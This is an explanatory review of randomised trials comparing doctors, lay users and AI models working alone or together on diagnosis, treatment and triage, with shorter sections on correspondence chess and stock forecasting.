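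Organisers are trying to make small advantages count again. A tournament that began in November 2025 tested a system that awards five points for a win and splits four after a draw, with three going to a player who finishes with more material. Players in another event must start from the kind of openings used in engine tournaments, according to a thread begun by Uski, *ICCF tries to value draws*.

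Edwards believes he still contributed something. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he describes his new opening moves and long-term plans as "computer checked but human inspired and directed". In a 2017 game against the Russian correspondence champion, for example, he prepared a bishop move that appears at first to lose a piece. Its strength becomes clear only several moves later, and he says both people and engines had missed the move. This is his own account, and he has not published a test of how often a current engine would find such moves by itself.

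He also thinks the room for such ideas has narrowed since engines began to use neural networks. He sees the main remaining hope in slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are locked and a plan takes more moves to work than an engine can calculate. He tried this in the 32nd final against Sergey Osipov, where he wanted to force one of Black's pawns down the board. After 71 moves, he thought the next step was possible but would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules. So he tried another plan, and Osipov drew.

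## Do doctors with AI do better than doctors or AI alone?

Doctors usually do better with a language model than without one, but they rarely do better than the model alone. The gain over unaided doctors is better established than the lead of human-computer teams in chess, because researchers randomly assigned which doctors got the AI. The comparison with the model alone is less certain, because the model's score depends on who prompts it and how carefully. Most of the trials use vignettes, or written medical cases, as test items.

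### GPT-4 in diagnosis and treatment

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written patient cases. For each case, the doctor named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their normal sources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. The rest had only the normal sources, so the "human alone" group could still search the web.

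Doctors scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 points (−4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Graders marked its answers alongside the doctors' without knowing which were which. The cases were unpublished, so the model could not have learned them in training.

The comparison wasn't quite equal, because the researchers refined their prompt over several rounds and included the full case, whereas the doctors got no training in prompting. The model's score is also imprecise, since it answered each case only three times. Its lead over the doctors without AI was 16 points, with an interval from 2 to 30. Still, the gap between the model's 92% alone and the 76% of doctors using it comes from how it was directed, since the model and the cases were the same. All 22 doctors whose transcripts survived had used GPT-4 rather than ignoring it.

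Better prompts might not have closed the gap. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of doctors' chat logs from a trial. Some doctors pasted in the whole case, while others copied parts of it, wrote their own summary or typed short searches. None of these approaches was linked to higher scores. The comparison is weak because the doctors chose how to ask, but it leaves open the possibility that much of the loss came after the model replied.

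A trial on treatment had a clearer result. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors five cases with decisions that often have no single right answer. For example, a doctor who finds a large lung nodule by chance might order a biopsy at once if the patient is unlikely to come back, or repeat the scans if the patient has a short life expectancy. The doctors received each case in stages and could not change earlier answers.

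Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and doctors without it 35.7%, an estimated difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). The scores look low because the marking scheme gave points for every action a panel of experts considered reasonable. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), explains that 40% is neither a pass nor a fail. GPT-4 alone, again with a prompt the researchers had developed, scored 43.7%. That is almost the same as the score of the doctors who used it, but the interval for the comparison runs from 9 points worse to 7 points better.

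The doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case (119 seconds, with an interval of 17 to 221). The extra time explains little of their lead, which was still 5.4 points after the researchers adjusted for it. The length of their answers explains more. Longer answers scored higher and wrong answers lost no points, so adding more of GPT-4's ideas could raise a doctor's score but not lower it. Adjusting for length cut the lead to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7), though this may remove some of the real benefit, since a more thorough plan is usually longer. The plans made with GPT-4 were more complete but not clearly safer, as the share of answers that could cause severe harm was nearly the same with it (7.7%) as without it (7.5%).

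The two trials conflict less than they seem to, because a true benefit of 4 or 5 points would fall within both confidence intervals. They differ more in how close doctors using GPT-4 came to the model's own score. In the treatment trial, GPT-4 alone scored about 7 points higher than unaided doctors, and doctors who used it gained nearly all of that. In the diagnosis trial, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher, but doctors who used it gained only 2.

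### Asking the AI before or after answering

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, kept the model the same and varied how doctors worked with it. (The published version is *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*.) They gave GPT-4 standing instructions to act as a diagnostic partner, and a facilitator showed the 70 doctors how to paste in the full case. Chance decided which of two procedures a doctor followed:

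- **AI first.** The doctor pasted in the case, read the model's analysis and then answered.
- **AI second.** The doctor answered with conventional sources, then pasted in the case together with those answers. The model was supposed to analyse the case independently before comparing the two opinions and criticising both. The doctor could then revise.

Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The adjusted difference was 3.0 points (interval −1.7 to 7.6), so the order may not matter to the overall score. Doctors did better on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first, by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16). Those parts most affect a patient, but together they were one of several secondary measures, and scores for listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis showed no difference.

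The model's second opinion was often not independent. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them first, compared with 3% when it was not. This happened even though its standing instructions were to do its own analysis before considering the doctor's. Lopez and colleagues later found the same pattern in newer models. A second opinion that repeats the doctor's diagnoses gives the doctor less chance to notice a mistake, which is a plausible reason to ask the model before sharing them. But a doctor who sees the model's answer first may copy it, so either order can leave only one independent opinion.

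Even so, consulting the AI second helped more often than it hurt. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

This trial used the same cases and marking scheme as the 2024 diagnosis trial, so the two are easy to compare. Doctors with conventional sources scored about the same in both (75% here and 74% in 2024). GPT-4 alone also scored similarly, with 87% to 90% here, depending on the method of calculation, and 92% in 2024. But GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 7 to 10 points when they used the structured procedures in this trial, and by only 2 points when they used an ordinary chat window in the earlier one. This suggests that how doctors worked with the model made a difference of several points.

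However, doctors were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other. A third of the GPT-4 group in the 2024 trial had used such a model at most once, while only 6 of the 70 doctors in the later trial had never used one. The trials also had different graders, and OpenAI may have updated the model between them. Everett and colleagues had no separate group without AI. Their 75% comes from the first answers of the AI-second doctors, some of whom might have improved just by reviewing the case again. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to the structured procedure or to an ordinary chat with the same model.

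### Access to GPT-5.4 and actual use

A much newer model did not remove the gap between assisted doctors and AI alone. The revised version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes a trial from April 2026 that tested 101 fully qualified general physicians on 100 cases. The cases came from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked, including other AI products. This produced 202 plans per condition.

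Specialists had rated how much good or harm each possible action would do. The score combines *precision*, the share of a plan's recommendations that the specialists considered appropriate, with *recall*, the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one. A short, careful plan can have high precision and still score badly because it leaves out something important.

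In the randomised comparison, physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the condition without it. This comparison measures the effect of having access to AI, and some physicians with access never used it. When Wu and colleagues instead compared plans by whether the physician had used AI, the gap was larger.

The larger gap is not necessarily a better estimate of what AI can do, because the physicians chose when to use it, and differences in skill or in the cases could account for some of the gap. Wu and colleagues describe this comparison as exploratory and don't treat it as causal. Non-use does hide some of the benefit, though. If half the physicians with access use the AI and each user gains 10 points, the average gain from access is only 5.

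Of the 101 physicians, 72 sent GPT-5.4 at least one message, across 222 cases, with an average of only 1.8 exchanges per case. Longer conversations were not associated with better plans (correlation −0.08), perhaps because physicians asked more when a case was hard. The transcripts show that physicians' plans omitted many of the model's good recommendations.

Assisted physicians also scored below leading models working alone. The comparison was fairly even, because the models answered the same cases under nearly the same instructions as the physicians. However, a prompt that asked for a complete answer raised the scores of general models and lowered those of specialised clinical tools, which already had their own standing instructions.

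The marking may also have favoured the models. Eight language models had proposed the possible actions that the specialists rated, and another model marked the plans. The marking model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, so careless marking is unlikely to explain the result. But it often counted an action as missing if a plan only implied it. A physician who left out routine follow-up because it seemed obvious would lose points that a model listing everything would keep.

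### Would adopting every suggestion have beaten both?

Wu and colleagues calculated how the physicians would have scored if they had added every one of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans. The combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the model's advice. An invented example shows how that can happen without any judgement about which advice is good:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
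|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's plan | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| AI's advice | 90% | 60% | 72% |
| Both lists combined | 86% | 75% | 80% |

Combining two lists can't lower recall, but it can lower precision, because the plan now contains both parties' mistakes. That does little harm here, since most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in the models' answers were omissions, the kind of error that a longer list corrects.

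The calculation is good evidence that the physicians knew things that were missing from the advice, but weaker evidence that physicians with AI would beat the best AI alone. GPT-5.4's score covers only what it told the physicians in their chats, and it gives narrow answers to narrow questions. It would be harder to beat if it were given the full case and told to be thorough. The score also leaves out the cost of extra tests.

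A program could merge the two lists without the physician choosing anything, and a second model might supply the missing items instead of the physician. Wu and colleagues found that models from different developers could improve on the best single model by reviewing each other's plans, if the final reviewer was strong. They did not test whether a physician's list adds more than a second model's.

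### Radiology and screening

Good advice can also fail to help when doctors give it too little weight. The conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists by the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar's team. An AI model read chest X-rays and estimated the probability of disease. It was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients with disease above those without it, and its probability estimates had smaller errors than those of 90% of them. Yet showing radiologists the model's estimates did not improve their accuracy on average.

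The team attributes this to "automation neglect", meaning that radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight. The advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was unsure, so the average effect of zero combines gains and losses. Rajpurkar proposes letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to radiologists, who would see its advice only when they were unsure. Three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed also divided the work between people and AI.

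A large trial in Sweden's breast screening programme had a better result. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises the trial, which randomly assigned the mammograms of 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.0, a ratio of 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51). AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44% and was no more likely to raise a false alarm.

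Finding more cancers isn't a clear benefit if some of them would never have caused harm. The trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, but it did count cancers that appeared between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial had no AI-only condition, so it can show whether radiologists do better with AI than without it, but not whether they do better than AI alone. It also changed how much reading the radiologists did, so it doesn't measure how well each radiologist used the AI's advice.

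Colonoscopy trials show similar gains. In one trial of 685 patients, software that marked suspicious growths during the procedure raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) from 40.4% to 54.8%. However, Sánchez also cites a before-and-after study in which doctors' unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely, though something else may have changed over the same period. If doctors do lose skill, uplift will grow because the human-alone score has dropped, even if doctors with AI do no better than before.

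### Larger gains in specialist cases

Two trials from 2026 found much larger gains in diagnosis than the 2-point gain in the 2024 trial. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists in France, on difficult kidney cases. Doctors in the AI group answered first, then saw fixed suggestions from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. Their final three choices included the correct diagnosis in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1% on the same cases.

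The kidney doctors lost most of the potential gain by rejecting good advice, which hurt their results more than accepting bad advice did. They had initially been wrong on 178 answers where GPT-5 was right. They corrected 85 of these, an adoption rate of 48%, and turned down the good suggestion on the other 93. The dermatology physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues had an adoption rate of 64%. Wrong suggestions led the kidney doctors to abandon only 1 of their 69 initially correct answers, but the 69 appear to include answers that GPT-5 agreed with, so the rate at which they resisted wrong advice is probably below 99%.

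Before seeing any suggestions, the AI group scored only 25.4%, 12 points below the group without AI, although both were working unaided. The AI group had fewer years of experience, and its members may have put less effort into a first answer because they knew help was coming. Their score rose 32 points after they saw GPT-5's suggestions, but the difference between the randomised groups, about 20 points, is a fairer estimate of the benefit. That difference is larger than the 2024 result, perhaps partly because the comparison group was weaker, with no other sources to consult.

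In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) found that students with GPT-4o did better than either students or GPT-4o alone. They gave 68 German medical students three cases of joint and immune disease. Students with GPT-4o named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without it and 71.6% for GPT-4o alone. The score for GPT-4o alone is a fair baseline because it comes from the replies that the students themselves received to a standard prompt.

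The synergy depends on a single case, however. The published percentages imply these counts of correct answers for the 34 students in the AI group:

| | GPT-4o alone | Students with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis case | 6 of 34 | 18 of 34 |
| Other two cases | 67 of 68 | 61 of 68 |
| Total | 73 of 102 | 79 of 102 |

The arthritis patient was a 20-year-old woman, and GPT-4o usually diagnosed the juvenile form of the disease. Its advice reduced the number of students with the right answer from 25 of 34 to 18. The students still beat GPT-4o on this case because most of them already knew the answer. Two students directed the model usefully, avoiding the mistake by asking about the age limit for the juvenile disease. On the other two cases, the students would have scored higher by always copying GPT-4o. With a different set of three cases, the synergy could easily have been negative.

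A trial of physicians in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues reported one of the largest gains among qualified doctors. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, the trial provided a course in AI literacy before testing, and physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without it. Bentegeac and colleagues take this as support for the idea that preparing users makes AI more effective, but they don't say whether the comparison group also took the course. If both groups did, the 29-point gap measures the effect of access to the model among trained physicians. If only the AI group did, the gap combines the effects of access and training. Isolating the effect of training would require giving both groups the model and only one the course, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues did.

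Training doesn't remove the risk of following bad advice either. Sánchez describes another trial in which a model's wrong answers misled physicians with AI-literacy training.

The table compares the trials that reported a score for all three conditions. Uplift and synergy are simple differences between the published scores, in percentage points, so some differ slightly from the adjusted estimates above:

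| | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | +2 | −16 |
| Goh and colleagues, treatment | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | +7.3 | −0.7 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87–90% | +10 | −2 to −5 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87–90% | +7 | −5 to −8 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | +20.3 | −19.6 |
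| Roemer and colleagues (students) | 32.4% | 77.5% | 71.6% | +45.1 | +5.9 |

The tasks and marking schemes differ, so a larger gain in one row doesn't mean those doctors were better at using AI. The kidney specialists gained ten times as many points as the doctors in the 2024 diagnosis trial, but they also trailed the model by more.

### Pooled studies

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of health care teams. It also found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI finished first and handed over to the other. Everett and colleagues made a different comparison, because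 doctors in both of their groups saw the AI's analysis before giving a final answer.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, looked specifically at language models and found that clinicians with AI did not consistently beat AI alone in studies that tested clinicians alone, AI alone and the two together. The quality of medical documentation improved, but about 26% to 36% of it still contained factual errors. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, note that the 2026 reviews found a substantial risk of bias, including from unpublished studies, so the average benefit may be smaller than the published trials suggest.

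The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that 121 of 140 reports (86%) were positive, but it warns against reading that figure as a measure of effectiveness. The outcomes included speed and user acceptance as well as accuracy, and the comparison was with people working alone.

Doctors and AI may gain more from working together on writing than on diagnosis. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care. An estimated 85.4% of ratings were 4 or higher for AI drafts that physicians had revised, compared with 64.6% for texts by physicians alone and 53.3% for texts by AI alone. This fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that human-AI combinations do better at creating something than at choosing an answer. However, the study used invented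 scenarios at a single centre, and the revised texts may have benefited from a second round of work as well as from the combination of physician and AI.

### What vignettes leave out

A vignette makes the task much easier for the model, because somebody has already questioned and examined the patient, chosen which test results to report and written it all down clearly. That is a large part of a doctor's work, and a score of 92% on the finished summary does not show that the model could produce one. The AI-alone scores therefore compare the model with doctors only on the part of the job that suits it best. Wu and colleagues started from real questions between doctors, but even they added missing details so that the cases would be clear enough to answer.

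In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors questioned patients simulated by GPT-4o in 260 spoken consultations. In about half of them, chosen at random, an assistant that also ran on GPT-4o models listened in and suggested diagnoses and further questions. The assistant had no access to the written case, so it could use only what the doctor's questions brought out.

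Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their choices in 74.6% of consultations with the AI assistant and 62.3% of those without it, a difference of 12.3 points (2.7 to 22.6). Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who could not see it made the same mistake on their own 38.8% of the time. The 17-point difference is the estimated effect of the bad advice, and it could be due to chance. Counting every shared error as over-reliance would have more than tripled that estimate.

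The doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, which probably made the assistant seem more useful than it would be in ordinary practice. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. Simulated patients also answer questions more reliably than real ones, who may forget a symptom or not think it worth mentioning.

Few trials of language models have involved real patients. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* summarises one that did, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. A generative AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' notes and recommendations, and the researchers judged it safe, but it did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. Many primary care patients get better whatever the clinician decides, so better decisions might prevent too few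 bad outcomes for a trial to detect. Some benefits, such as those of catching a chronic disease early, could also take years to appear.

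## Why do people using a medical chatbot do worse than the chatbot alone?

People who ask a chatbot about symptoms often leave out necessary details, and then struggle to pick the right diagnosis from its suggestions. The main evidence comes from the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues, which is also the source of the two headache conversations. The members of the public in this trial did not benefit from using a language model, although doctors usually do.

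The trial ran from August to October 2024 with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each read one or two of ten scenarios about a patient at home, with illnesses ranging from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants chose a course of action and named all the conditions they considered relevant. Their answer on conditions counted as correct if at least one matched the doctors' lists.

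Chance decided whether a participant used GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually that of the National Health Service. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and the same questions, without a user:

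| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Named a relevant condition** | | | |
| Model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with users | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Users' final answers | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| **Chose the right course of action** | | | |
| Model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Users' final answers | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

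The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (1.45 to 2.13), which corresponds to a success rate of at most about 48% for the control group. The two groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action.

The control group, who used online searches or their own judgement, did better than chatbot users at naming conditions, but the trial found no such advantage in choosing care. Bean and colleagues write more broadly on the project's web page that people are better off with those methods. Chatbot users also named fewer of the most serious conditions, which fits a warning from Rebecca Payne, the study's lead medical practitioner, in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that chatbots can fail to recognise when someone needs urgent help. But both groups tended to underestimate how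 urgent the cases were, and the chatbot users were not clearly worse.

### From the full scenario to the final answer

GPT-4o's success rate was 29 percentage points lower in conversation with users than when it worked alone. The success rate of the users' answers was at least another 31 points lower.

Missing information probably explains much of the first drop. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either on their own or because the model asked, and the other nine never did. Nine out of 30 is close to the size of the drop, but the sample is small, and the researchers don't report whether those nine conversations were the ones that failed.

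The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia", and wrote about that instead of the illness. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested 17 models on medical questions and found that conversation over several turns can itself make models less reliable.

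Chance could also explain why the two headache patients got opposite advice. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave OpenAI's models 45 cases ten times each. One model, o4-mini-high, gave both right and wrong advice on 20 of the 45 cases, although the wording of each case stayed the same.

The second drop happened after the model had replied. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so users chose only slightly better than chance. The dermatology physicians who used CORA could tell good advice from bad more reliably, but they had medical training and could check the assistant's sources.

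Some users judged the advice by its tone. One said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately withheld a symptom so they could test the model's suggestions against it later, which is a sensible check but leaves the model with less information. A few users noticed a mistake and steered the conversation away from it, so people without medical training can sometimes direct a model well.

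### How much of the gap comes from counting guesses?

The fall from 94.7% to under 34.5% exaggerates how much medical accuracy was lost, because a longer list of conditions is more likely to include a correct one. If each guess had an independent 34% chance of being right, two guesses would include a correct condition 56% of the time, and seven would 95% of the time. Real guesses aren't independent, and Bean and colleagues don't report in the main text how many conditions the models listed when working alone. But a model that gave a long list could have scored far higher than a user who wrote down one item from it, even if the model's best guess was no better than the user's.

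The same problem affects the comparison between the model alone and the model in conversation. The researchers asked the model alone to name relevant conditions, whereas a user might ask only whether to see a doctor. The model might answer that question well without naming any condition.

Users had a reason to write longer lists, since the researchers asked them for every relevant condition and didn't deduct points for wrong ones. Leaving out a correct suggestion was therefore a loss under the trial's rules. It would matter less at home, where a person needs to know whether to go to hospital more than they need a complete list of possible diagnoses.

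Choosing a course of action is a fairer test, because the model and the user each picked one option out of five. GPT-4o alone did at least 20 points better than its users on this measure, and Command R+ did at least 11 points better. Llama 3's lead was about five points and could be due to chance. So the gap is real for two of the three models, but much smaller than the headline figure. Even GPT-4o chose wrongly in more than a third of its attempts, so users who always followed its advice would still often have been wrong.

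As in the doctors' trials, the models alone had the advantage of a complete written case. Participants had read the same text, so they could have passed on everything in it. A real patient has no such text, which could make the loss larger. But real patients can answer questions the scenario doesn't cover, such as whether pressing on a spot hurts. They also have more at stake than participants who earned £2.25 for acting out an illness, though fear and pain could make them worse at explaining their symptoms. The trial can't show which of these effects is larger.

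### Exam questions and simulated patients

Companies often test medical models without users. Bean and colleagues checked whether two such tests would have predicted the results of their study with users. The first used 236 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam that mentioned the conditions in the study's scenarios. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark, but their scores had almost no relation to how well people did with them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users answered that scenario correctly.

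For the second test, the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models. These simulated patients did much better than people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time. Their choices also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. The scenarios in which they were good at naming conditions were also different from those in which people were.

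Simulated patients may succeed too easily because they communicate better than most people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 non-medical tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and rarely showed frustration or ambiguity, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

*Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that guides patients through 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. In simulated conversations, it followed the flowcharts correctly 99.1% of the time. Flowcharts may well help, since they tell the chatbot which question to ask next, but this score is weak evidence of how the chatbot would do with people who misunderstand a question or answer a different one.

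### Do newer models give better advice?

The three models in the Oxford trial are now old. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that newer ones would probably do better on medical tests, but it is less clear that they give better advice about where to seek care. Kopka and colleagues tested 22 OpenAI models released up to GPT-5.2, using cases that real people had posted online while deciding whether to see a doctor. Accuracy did not improve overall with newer releases. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. GPT-5.2 with reasoning on was wrong in 217 of 450 answers, and in all but one of these, it recommended more urgent care than two physicians thought necessary.

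Excess caution is less dangerous than missing an emergency, though it could send many people to doctors they don't need. Only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, so the study provides little evidence about how well the models detect them.

How researchers ask for the answer also affects these scores. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined a widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated 51.6% of emergencies. They ran six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the original study's 60 basic cases. With the original exam-style prompt, the models gave acceptable advice 81.8% of the time. The figure was 84.4% when the cases were rewritten in a patient's voice, with every fact kept, and the models still had to answer with one of four letters. It was 78.7% when the models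 answered the same rewritten cases in free text.

The 84.4% result suggests that everyday language does little harm to newer models' answers as long as the message contains all the facts. If so, the omissions in the Oxford transcripts are a more likely cause of the users' poor results than their lack of medical vocabulary. This inference combines results from different models and cases, so a trial would have to confirm it.

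On the four clearest emergencies, the models appeared to underestimate the urgency in 17% of answers to the exam-style prompt and 50% of free-text answers. All the free-text answers counted as underestimates still advised seeing a doctor the same day, and 60% of the free-text answers told the patient to seek more urgent care depending on something they should check or report. A test that ends after one reply can't show whether the patient would have checked, or what the model would have advised next.

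### Chatbots that ask more questions

If missing information causes much of the loss, a chatbot could reduce that loss by asking for what it needs, as a doctor does. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that language models are not yet safe to make clinical decisions on their own, citing the Oxford trial as part of its evidence. It attributes the models' failure to ask to a missing objective rather than missing knowledge. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) calls for chatbots that draw out details patients may not know are relevant.

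Google researchers have built such a chatbot from Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the ordinary model. The ordinary model asked nothing in 90% of its first replies, while the new chatbot asked a specific clarifying question in 88%. In a trial, 130 people used both for a health question of their own. The participants found the new chatbot more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use next time.

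Users may not answer a chatbot's questions. In an earlier round of interviews, only one of ten participants directly answered the questions scattered through the chatbot's long replies. One person took them for "rhetorical questions". The researchers then put the questions in a separate column from the answer, and people responded much more often. The final version differed from ordinary Gemini in both training and layout, so the trial can't separate their effects. The trial also measured satisfaction, so it doesn't show that people made better decisions.

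In a larger trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations with 802 American adults who wanted to prepare for a medical appointment. All of them used Gemini 2.5 Flash and saw the same screen. The model had only brief standing instructions for some participants, chosen at random, and longer ones for the rest. The longer instructions told it to gather background, explain what to expect and help the patient choose questions for the doctor.

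| | Brief instructions | Structured instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians rated every step comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinicians rated every step safe | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| Patients felt prepared for the visit | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patients felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |

The difference in safety could be due to chance. The other differences are direct evidence that direction matters when the model is fixed, but the direction came from Google's designers and the patients never saw it. This is encouraging for people who are bad at prompting, since they could benefit without learning to prompt better.

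Clinicians reviewed only 272 conversations, all of which patients had finished, and patients answered the survey after only 460 of the 866 conversations. The two sets of ratings were not significantly correlated, so a patient who felt well prepared had not necessarily received better information. Only 59 people reported in a later survey that they had seen a clinician, too few to show whether the preparation improved the visit.

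Chatbots have also taken histories from real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's AMIE system questioned people with urgent complaints at a primary care clinic and offered possible diagnoses. Clinicians supervised the conversations live and never had to stop one for safety. The study tested feasibility and calls for larger comparative studies to establish whether AMIE improves care.

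*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, has a better design for measuring the gap between people using a chatbot and the chatbot alone. According to its register entry, 6,360 people each read one of 48 cases, answered it unaided, and then answered again after using either a search engine or a DeepSeek model. The researchers also tested DeepSeek's models alone and 33 physicians on the same cases. Participants could list at most three possible causes, ranked, so applying the same limit to the models would remove the advantage of a longer list. The entry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

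## What have studies in finance and business measured?

Studies of stock forecasting and lending have found that human judgement can improve on an AI's predictions, but few measured how well a person directs an AI. Some had a program combine people's forecasts with its own, while others varied who could overrule the AI or who had access to it. Profit is also a noisier measure of performance than the number of correct diagnoses, because even a good decision can lose money.

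### Analysts' forecasts as data for an AI

Stock analysts publish target prices, which are forecasts of a share's price in 12 months. For *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built an "AI analyst" to make the same forecasts. The program combines three machine-learning methods to find patterns in past share prices, company accounts, industry and economic figures, and the tone of companies' official filings. It is not a language model, and nobody writes prompts for it.

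In a January 2022 draft, Cao and colleagues compared the program's forecasts with 820,099 forecasts that analysts made between 2001 and 2018. For each analyst's forecast, the program learned from at least the previous three years of data and used only information from before the forecast's date. It was not given any analysts' forecasts, but the researchers added them to the data for a second version, called "Man + Machine".

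The results changed somewhat before publication. The published figures here come from Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024) and a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect:

| | 2022 draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| AI analyst closer to the actual price than the human analyst | 55.9% | 54.5% |
| Man + Machine closer than the AI analyst | 55.8% | 54.8% |
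| Analysts' extreme errors that Man + Machine avoided | 76.3% | about 90% |
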